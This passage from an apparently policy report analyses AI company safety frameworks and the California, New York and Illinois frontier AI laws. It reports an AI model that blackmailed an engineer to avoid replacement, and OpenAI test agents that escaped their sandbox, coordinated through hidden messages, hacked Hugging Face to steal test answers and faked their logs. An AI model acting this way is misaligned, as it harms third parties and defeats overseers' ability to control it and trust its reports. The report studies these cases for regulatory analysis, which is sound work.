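| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |

The low ceiling for risk analysis is the most relevant result for the testbed argument. Companies can copy audits and risk committees from banking or aviation without experimenting. Experiments would be most useful for working out how much risk from a model is acceptable and how good a safeguard must be at a given level of danger, because nobody has a mature method for deciding either. But no framework sets a measurable standard for deployment safeguards, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks.

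Good provisions have not spread much either. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading. For example, G42 has a dedicated risk committee and promises annual outside audits, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. But smaller companies may promise more because their models are less likely to require them to act on those promises, and SaferAI, which produced the scores, helped G42 write its framework.

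These scores measure how complete a document is, so they cannot replace the results of an experiment. A company earns credit for having a threshold even if it is far too high to catch a dangerous model. The scores also do not show whether companies keep their promises. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which came before the company dropped the general promise to pause.

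### The missing measure of results

Two releases in April 2026 came close to a natural experiment in cybersecurity. Anterola and colleagues compared them on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed the model as "High" under its framework, added safeguards and started an access program for trusted users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold, so it called for no response, and any precautions were up to the company.

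This was a real difference in policy, and there was a common test of what the models could do, but no common measure of how many attackers tried to use each model, how many got past the safeguards, or how much damage they did. Anterola and colleagues had to choose the figures themselves when estimating how much difference vetted access makes. Replacing their guesses would require measured rates of jailbreaks, stolen accounts and failed identity checks.

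Biology is even harder. Anterola and colleagues calculate the risk as the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the harm if it does. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing six stages, from the first idea to the release of the weapon. If each stage has a 1 in 2 chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the attempt has a 1 in 64 chance overall. A model that makes success at the first stage certain doubles this to 1 in 32. But if one later stage has only a 1 in 1,000 chance, the same help raises the overall chance from 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 16,000.

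Existing tests mostly cover the first stage and part of the third, where the obstacle is a lack of information. No agreed tests measure AI assistance with the fourth and fifth stages, which depend on physical work and practical skill. Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too limited to set a common numerical threshold for biological risk.

Outsiders also cannot count on seeing the results that do exist. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies promises to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Some developers still adopted classifiers like Anthropic's, and legislators copied the idea of requiring a framework, without a comparative measurement of what either achieves.

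### Separating a framework's effect from other causes

Even with better measurements, there would be too few companies and too few catastrophes to compare frameworks reliably. Suppose a strong framework halves a company's chance of causing a catastrophe each year, from 2 percent to 1 percent, and that six companies have strong frameworks and six have weak ones. Over ten years, the expected number of catastrophes would be 1.2 in the weak group and 0.6 in the strong group, so the strong group could easily have more by luck. Less severe incidents are more common, but companies have not been counting them in the same way. New reporting laws may eventually produce shared data on them.

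A company that writes a strict framework is probably more careful in other ways too, so a good safety record would not show that the framework was responsible. The companies also influence one another. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework allows the company to defend a release on the grounds that it adds little risk relative to what competitors have done, and OpenAI and Anthropic have had similar clauses. If one company lowers its standards, the others may then lower theirs, which would make comparisons between them less informative. Campbell would have had the same problem comparing Connecticut with its neighbors if they had changed their enforcement whenever Connecticut did.

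Companies can also change their frameworks at any time, including when a model is about to cross a threshold. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for automating AI research partly as doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, but the next version of its framework referred only to "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They acknowledge that the companies' internal practice may not have changed, but outsiders still lost a fixed point of comparison.

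Campbell advised officials to keep an imperfect measure if replacing it would make the old and new figures impossible to compare. When a reforming police chief took over in Chicago, reported petty thefts rose sharply because his officers had begun to record them properly, so anyone judging the reform by the crime figures would have thought it a failure.

### What one company can teach

Studying a single company closely avoids some of these problems, because a researcher can follow the reasons for each decision. Bennett (2022), in *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies*, describes such research as Bayesian, meaning that the researcher starts with some degree of belief in each rival explanation and revises it as evidence comes in. Collier, in *The Comparative Method*, reports a more doubtful view from the political scientist Arend Lijphart, who held that a single case should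 carry little weight in testing a theory, though it can raise doubts about the theory.

How much a single case shows depends on the claim being tested. Anthropic's experience is nearly enough to reject the claim that no large developer can afford to screen for weapons advice, because if that were true, the company would very probably have dropped its classifiers within a year.

If biological attacks using the model are rare even without the classifiers, a year without one is weak evidence that the classifiers prevent them. Suppose working classifiers would cut the chance of an attack tenfold, from 1 percent a year to 0.1 percent. A year without an attack then has a probability of 99.9 percent if the classifiers work and 99 percent if they are useless, so observing such a year should raise the odds that they work by less than 1 percent.

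### Changes that would make the differences useful

Companies could learn much more from one another if they used the same tests and kept their different safeguards. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for cyber risk, under which any model that completes the network attack within a fixed computing budget would need stronger safeguards. Companies could still set stricter thresholds. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) proposes that standards bodies break each dangerous ability into the smaller skills it requires, so that everyone tests for the same things. He suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could start this work before the formal process is finished.

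Safeguards also need a common test. One outside team could attack every company's biological filters with the same time and budget, and publish how long it took to get through each one. This would show which designs are harder to beat without waiting for a real attack, though it would not show how many real attacks the filters prevent.

A single company could run some experiments itself. Campbell recommended introducing a reform in stages and choosing at random who gets it first. A developer could put a new filter on a random half of its accounts and compare how often legitimate biology questions are blocked in each half. It should not leave dangerous requests unfiltered to create a control group, so it would have to hire testers to measure protection. When the developer changes a threshold, it could apply the old and new versions to the same model and publish both results.

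Campbell also wanted politicians to commit themselves to solving a problem rather than to a particular solution. They would announce that they were trying one policy and name the one they would try next if it failed. A company could likewise state which test result would make it replace a filter, and what it would use instead. It could then report a failure as part of the plan. Campbell called officials who cannot risk a bad result "trapped administrators" and advised them, with some sarcasm, to rely on grateful testimonials. A company that sells a model and also judges the model's safeguards is in much the same position.

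## California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, made it a violation of state law for a company to break its own safety framework. For more than two years before that, a company that did so risked little more than bad publicity. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law of its kind, so it offers the first chance to see whether lawmakers used anything that companies had learned.

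### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, was much stricter. It would have required developers of the largest models to have safety protocols before they began training, including a way to shut the model down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required outside auditors and created a state Board of Frontier Models to set standards for them, according to the September analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). A developer whose model caused serious harm could have owed up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30 percent for a repeat offense.

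OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, and eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models. He wanted rules informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

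Newsom then requested that analysis from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and others can check what they disclose through means such as incident reports and outside evaluations. The report did not endorse a bill.

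Senator Wiener's SB 53 began in January 2025 as a modest proposal to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In July he added requirements to publish safety protocols and report incidents. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning the pledges that companies had made in Seoul. A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed to strengthen it with changes that included capability thresholds and annual outside audits.

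Amendments in early September took much of this out again.

| Subject | Drafts of summer 2025 | Law as enacted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Unauthorized access to model weights | Developer always reports it | Developer reports it only if it leads to death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
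| Risks from a company's internal use of models | Published assessments | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Work by outside testers | Results, the access they had, and any limits on what they could disclose | The extent to which they were involved |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address these risks |

According to the committee's September analysis, the cuts responded to opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes them to tech industry lobbying. Either way, legislators learned what companies would accept rather than which rules reduce risk. The Senate agreed to the amended bill by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

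Of the provisions cut from the bill, the audit requirement matters most for the testbed argument. Auditors would have checked whether each developer followed its own protocol, and the committee had chosen a 2030 start date to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. Without audits, enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

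A year later, legislators returned to the shortage of auditors and passed SB 813, which requires the state to certify independent organizations to test frontier models by January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) reported in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that Newsom had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits by mid-September 2026.

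### What the law requires

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, a figure SB 1047 also used. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The law is about catastrophic risk. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes information that people can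 already find in much the same form elsewhere.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. It must explain how it sets capability thresholds and tests whether a model has reached them, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, its response to incidents, its internal governance, and the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Finally, it must describe how it draws on existing standards and when it updates the framework.

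Frontier developers must publish a transparency report for each new model by the day they release it. For smaller developers, the report is little more than a list of intended uses, supported languages and contact details. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

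All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law's definition of a critical safety incident covers incidents that cause harm. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

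The whistleblower rules are narrow as written, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had weakened them. California already protected employees who report illegal conduct, but the working group had noted that releasing a model in breach of a company's safety policy might not be illegal. SB 53, however, makes it illegal for a company to breach its framework, so an engineer with no safety role can rely on the older law to report a breach, but not to report a danger that breaks no rule. Contractors who test models get no protection from the new rules for reporting either.

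### How a company's promises became enforceable

The July text of Wiener's bill required a large developer to write, implement and publish a protocol. By September the bill also required the developer to "comply with" the protocol. Only the attorney general can sue a developer that does not comply, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. California does not require such tests, but having made the promise, the developer violates the law if it releases a model without them. It also violates the law if it falsely claims the tests were done, unless it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

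The developer can remove the obligation by deleting the promise from its framework. It must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change, but the law does not restrict what it may remove or require an official to approve the change. Read literally, the rule lets a company drop the tests, release the model, and explain the change a few weeks later. The transparency report would still have to state to what extent outsiders took part.

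Even so, the duty to give a reason improves on the voluntary revisions that Zhu studied. The law does not require developers to list the changes, so readers still have to compare the two versions themselves.

Fining companies for broken promises also gives them a reason to make fewer promises or to word them loosely. In the first public dispute under the law, in February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. OpenAI denied it and argued that the relevant language in its Preparedness Framework was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If ambiguity succeeds as a defense, companies will have little reason to write more clearly.

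### Where the clauses came from

The law's main ideas could have come from the companies' frameworks, SB 1047, the working group, and a proposal by Anthropic. In *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, Anthropic called for a public "Secure Development Framework" and suggested that the rules apply only to companies with more than about $100 million in annual revenue. Its later summary of the proposal also listed reports on each model, protection for whistleblowers, and a ban on lying about compliance.

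| Clause | Likely source | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published framework | Developer frameworks, with SB 1047's safety protocols as a precedent | The legislature's findings credit the companies, and Wiener referred to their Seoul pledges |
| Capability thresholds set by the company | Developer frameworks, through the working group | The Assembly committee added them as part of the group's advice |
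| Transparency reports | Developers' existing model reports and the working group | A company's usual system card or model card satisfies the duty |
| Incident reports | Working group | The group recommended mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users |
| Risks from internal use | Working group | The committee cited its warning about models that deceive their overseers |
| Whistleblower protection | SB 1047 and the working group | SB 53 had it before the July expansion |
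| Compute threshold and public computing cluster | SB 1047 | Both bills contain them |
| Revenue test | Possibly Anthropic's proposal | Both started at $100 million |
| Ban on false claims of compliance | Possibly Anthropic's proposal | Legislators added it after the July text |
| Outside audit, later removed | SB 1047 and the working group | The committee linked it to the group's advice on outside assessment |

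Anthropic's influence is the hardest to judge. The company published its proposal on 7 July 2025, according to Axios (2025), and the expanded bill is dated the next day. That was hardly enough time to draft the bill from the published proposal, though Wiener's staff may have spoken to the company earlier. Most of the ideas the proposal and the bill share also appear in SB 1047 or the working group's report.

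The revenue test is more likely to have come from Anthropic's proposal, because the committee added it about a week after the proposal. But the committee did not credit Anthropic and said the test was meant to spare startups. The $100 million figure had also appeared in SB 1047, which applied it to the cost of training a model. The idea did not come from the working group, which had advised against such tests because small companies can build risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Legislators moved further from that advice in September, when they raised the cutoff to $500 million, and business groups quoted the advice when they opposed the amended bill.

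Companies' test results also helped persuade legislators that they needed a law. The working group wrote that evidence of risks from weapons and loss of control had grown between its draft in March 2025 and its final report in June, and that companies' reporting showed "concerning capability jumps". Wiener quoted this when he expanded the bill. The Assembly committee described an experiment from Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models, in which a model learned that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and then moved to blackmail the engineer. Such findings may also explain why deception is on the list of reportable incidents.

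### How much California borrowed

California adopted the full form of a company safety framework in SB 53 and added penalties. In this sense, Williams and Freund are right to call the company frameworks a foundation for the law.

SB 53 also covers most of the nine elements that METR found in company frameworks: thresholds, safeguards, weight security, oversight and updates. But it leaves out the commitments that would burden a company most. It does not require companies to explain when they would stop developing a model or hold one back, although most of the frameworks did. The closest requirement is that companies describe how they review their safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. The law also does not mention testing thoroughly enough to draw out a model's full abilities.

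SB 53 did not adopt capability thresholds or specific safeguards from the voluntary frameworks. Its figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage determine which risks a developer's framework must address, but not whether a particular model needs stronger protection. Because the law specifies no safeguards, a developer meets its duty by describing whatever it does, and critics say the law sets no minimum standard.

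Legislators could have written nearly all of this at the end of 2023, after Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks. The most likely exceptions are the clauses on internal use and deceptive models, because some of the evidence for them came from later tests. SB 53 therefore gives little support to the premise that lawmakers use what companies learn.

Experience with voluntary frameworks can justify some of the omissions. Anthropic argued in July 2025 that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months, and it had already abandoned its own fixed test intervals and safety margin. This justifies leaving out numbers, but legislators could still have required large developers to filter biological weapons requests, as Anthropic already did, without specifying how the filters worked.

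### Anthropic's two frameworks

Before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what it thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) lists two documents for OpenAI as well, a Frontier Governance Framework and the Preparedness Framework.

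Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and sorts models into capability tiers for these risks. Its coverage of cyberattacks goes further than the voluntary policy, which still had no cyber threshold in April 2026. The law probably contributed to this difference, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks.

The split weakens the link between the law and the documents that inspired it. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic revised its voluntary policy to remove its general promise to pause. It did so openly and gave its reasons, but SB 53 did not require it to keep the promise. A company that puts its boldest promises in a voluntary document can hope that the attorney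 general won't be able to enforce them.

Designating a separate framework for SB 53 might not keep Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) outside the law. The statute defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the policy describes itself as a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, so the attorney general could argue that it counts as well. Anthropic would presumably answer that the law requires one framework and that it has designated another document. Keeping the two documents separate probably leads Anthropic to publish more ambitious goals than it would if each one carried a possible fine.

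### The first year

The law's biggest test came in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI gave a large group of AI agents a cybersecurity test. The agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board where others had left secret messages, and 700 joined the attack. They also faked parts of their activity logs. KQED reported that Hugging Face shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

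California received no information about the hack through SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Most categories of reportable incident involve death or injury, and the hack caused neither. The clause on deceptive models is a closer call, because the agents hid their activity but did so during a test of hacking rather than honesty. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought it "far from clear" whether existing laws required a report.

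The September cuts to SB 53 are probably why it did not cover the hack. The July text required developers to report a loss of control that caused financial damage, which a break-in at another company could easily do. It also required them to report deception, with no need to show that the deception raised catastrophic risk. Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the hack too. He wrote that bill and was running for Congress when he said so, but the July text of SB 53 supports his broader point that the compromise deprived the state of information.

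Outsiders got their information because OpenAI chose to provide it. The company let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. They used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, which the company supplied free, The Next Web reported. A mandatory audit could have covered the excluded subjects, but the audits that legislators removed from SB 53 would not have started until 2030, too late to help in this case.

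The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta had been building an AI accountability program since early 2026, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He later opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of Politico's story, lists consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights laws among his concerns, but not SB 53. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December.

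OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to make it stricter. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). This is closer to what the testbed argument predicts than anything in the law itself, because a company discovered that its safeguards were inadequate, improved them and asked the state to require the same of others. However, OpenAI did this only after a break-in at another company. It also had a commercial motive. It had already paid for expensive new controls, and Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the same requirements could burden smaller rivals, though he added that the protections might still be necessary.

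Bonta and a state senator have since gone further by introducing a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of how to implement SB 53, Ziosi and twelve co-authors are more hopeful about the existing law as a source of evidence. But they warn that early decisions about how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should handle incident reports will shape California's approach for years. They want the state to make sure it hears about serious incidents, build its capacity for evaluation, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Some of them have a stake in how the law is carried out. Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group, now works at Anthropic, and another co-author has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

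The co-authors also write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. This overstates the statute, which provides for no inspections or audits. The public will not be able to verify much either. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports on incidents from January 2027, but these will combine the cases and leave out the companies' names.

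## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December on the condition that legislators rewrite it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. New York took most of its final text from California, and Illinois borrowed heavily from both. The similarity of the three laws is therefore weaker evidence that company frameworks taught legislators something than it would be if the states had worked separately.

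### How New York's bill changed

The first draft, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was the strictest. It required a yearly outside audit and protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. Fines could reach 5 percent of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, or 15 percent for a repeat violation. Both percentages were half those in California's vetoed SB 1047. Legislators removed the audits and the whistleblower protection before passing the bill in June. CSIS reports that the audit requirement had met fierce opposition.

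The June version, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), was still stricter than SB 53. It required developers to apply "appropriate safeguards" and barred them from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 1047 had contained the same ban, as Gluck notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection had merit, since the bill did not define an unreasonable risk and no existing test could settle whether a model posed one. Legislators removed the duty instead of making it more specific.

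The table compares the June version with the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026).

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in 2026 | Closer to SB 53? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some smaller models trained on the output of such models | More than 10^26 operations, whatever the cost | Yes, identical |
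| Companies with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Yes, identical |
| Safety duties | Follow a safety protocol, apply appropriate safeguards, and release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a framework on ten subjects, and report on each new model | Yes, nearly identical |
| Outside review | None, but developers had to keep records that would let others repeat their tests | None, but developers must state how far outsiders took part | Yes, identical |
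| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Only the 24-hour rule; California otherwise allows 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Mostly; California's stays at $1 million |
| State oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division | A new office that registers developers and can make rules | No |

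The new revenue test lets some well-funded companies avoid the main duties. A startup that has spent $300 million on computing but earns $50 million a year would have needed a full safety protocol under the June version. Under the amended law, it must file only a short report on each model and reports of critical incidents, and the penalties for failing to file them apply only to large developers.

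New York also adopted California's narrow definition of a reportable incident. Under the June version, developers would have had to report a model that acted on its own in ways no user had requested, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the incident clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. Both arguably happened when OpenAI's agents left their test and broke into Hugging Face. The June version would have taken effect in March 2026, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in to New York within 72 hours. The amended law does not take effect until January 2027, and California officials said the break-in did not meet the definition it now uses.

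The amendments also gave New York a potentially important power that California lacks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can require additional reporting or publication without new legislation. For example, it could ask companies for more information after an incident.

### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the same models, companies and catastrophic risks as California's and New York's laws. It combines California's whistleblower protection with New York's register of developers, penalties and incident deadlines. The statute usually requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, though CSIS gives the deadline as 15 days. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the act as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers.

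From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the duty applies. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and the state does not license auditors, so a company that dislikes one year's report can hire someone more lenient the next.

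The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and public reports, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether the developer's thresholds are low enough or its safeguards work. For example, if a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will attack a model's biological filters before release, an auditor can read the unredacted test records to establish whether they did. The developer may have kept that promise even if the experts broke through the filters in an hour.

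Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact that copy too. New York's first draft would have let the attorney general read the unredacted report.

That draft also would have made audits more useful by requiring developers to write their protocols in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. Illinois adopted the audit without this requirement, so its auditors may find some promises too vague to verify. OpenAI has already used the ambiguity of its own framework as a defense in California. A bill introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) in May would address this problem by asking outside verifiers to report where a framework needs more clarity. Under the bill, only state-accredited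 verifiers could do this work from 2029.

Even so, SB 315 is an advance on SB 53, which requires no audits. The Illinois House passed it unanimously (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). AI safety experts told WIRED that it would be the nation's leading check on the power of major AI companies (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups raised concerns about liability, standards and the effects on open-source work (Particle News, *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third‑Party Audits of Frontier AI*). The two companies' support makes more sense because an auditor will hold them only to promises they wrote themselves. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) also describes the audits as a check on companies' compliance with their own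 standards.

Levi and colleagues call the three laws part of an emerging patchwork, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that they form a de facto national standard. For frameworks, "national standard" is more accurate, because a company can write one document that satisfies all three states. Illinois lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so few developers could give up doing business there.

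### Where the wording came from

All three laws require a framework to cover the same ten subjects, in the same order and almost the same words. New York's legislature also repeated California's finding that developers had voluntarily made frameworks "an industry best practice". Illinois Senate Republicans acknowledged in *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) that SB 315 followed the California and New York laws. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), borrowed the title of California's act and proposed a public computing service called ILCompute.

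The core of Illinois's audit clause comes almost word for word from New York's draft of March 2025. Illinois added rules on auditors' competence, pay and conflicts of interest, and it also requires auditors to explain their methods. Under the copied part, auditors must assess how a company designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for compliance. This is clearly a leftover, because New York's draft required companies to designate such staff and SB 315 does not. An earlier bill, SB 1047, also included an audit.

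Company frameworks therefore influenced New York and Illinois mostly through SB 53. Legislators may still have thought about the text they copied. CSIS found that lawmakers in different states coordinated, and that many of the same companies, academics and advocacy groups advised them. But because the three states' laws share the same text, together they provide little more evidence that legislators learned from companies than California's law does alone.

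On the four levels of borrowing, the two laws get the same grades as SB 53.

| Level | RAISE Act as amended | SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form | Borrowed in full | Borrowed in full, with an outside audit added |
| List of contents | Ten subjects, from SB 53 | The same ten subjects |
| Thresholds | None; each developer sets its own | None; each developer sets its own |
| Required safeguards | None, after legislators removed the general duty in the June version | None |

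Illinois had a better opportunity than New York to use what companies had learned, because Hochul and the New York legislature had settled on their changes to the RAISE Act by the end of 2025. Anthropic published its account of the "zone of ambiguity" in February 2026, three months before the Illinois House voted. Illinois legislators could have responded by requiring each framework to state what the developer will do when its tests cannot rule out a danger, but SB 315 contains no such requirement.

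CSIS describes the states as "laboratories of democracy", and Illinois's audit requirement is a real difference between their laws. But the audit's effect will be hard to measure because the same few companies operate in all three states. An audit that makes OpenAI more careful in Illinois will probably make it more careful everywhere, which leaves no unaudited group for comparison. Researchers could compare each company before and after 2028, but its models and the other rules it must follow will also have changed.

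Michigan and Massachusetts were considering similar bills when CSIS completed its comparison in June 2026, both at an earlier stage. Michigan's HB 4668 would also require audits. It would cover some cheaper models, because a developer would qualify by spending more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on all its models over the previous year. However, it would let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. Massachusetts's S. 2630 would add almost nothing to SB 53, since it uses the same tests for coverage and leaves outside review optional.

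### Following a federal standard instead

California, New York and Illinois all included equivalence clauses in their laws in case the federal government adopted similar rules. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains how the clauses work. A state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's requirements. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard. After that, meeting the standard satisfies the matching state duty, and failing to meet it violates state law.

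In California and New York, the clause covers only incident reports, and New York still requires a copy of each report sent to federal authorities. Illinois's clause can cover the whole act, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits. Suppose a federal rule required only that developers report catastrophic incidents within 48 hours. New York could accept these reports in place of the ones its own law requires, but developers would still have to publish their frameworks. Illinois could not accept the rule because it would not require audits.

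A state can designate guidance as well as law, so a voluntary federal standard could become binding on any developer that chose to follow it in this way. A rival Illinois bill would have offered developers more in return for following outside standards. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have shielded developers that published a safety protocol and transparency report from liability for critical harms, unless they caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. Developers could have met the publication requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

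The equivalence clauses may also help the state laws survive. Courts sometimes rule that a federal law overrides a state law even though Congress did not say so, for instance because a company cannot obey both. Morrison Foerster expects the clauses to make such a ruling less likely because they let state officials remove overlapping duties. The clauses would not protect the state laws if Congress explicitly overrode them.

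## The European Union's Code of Practice

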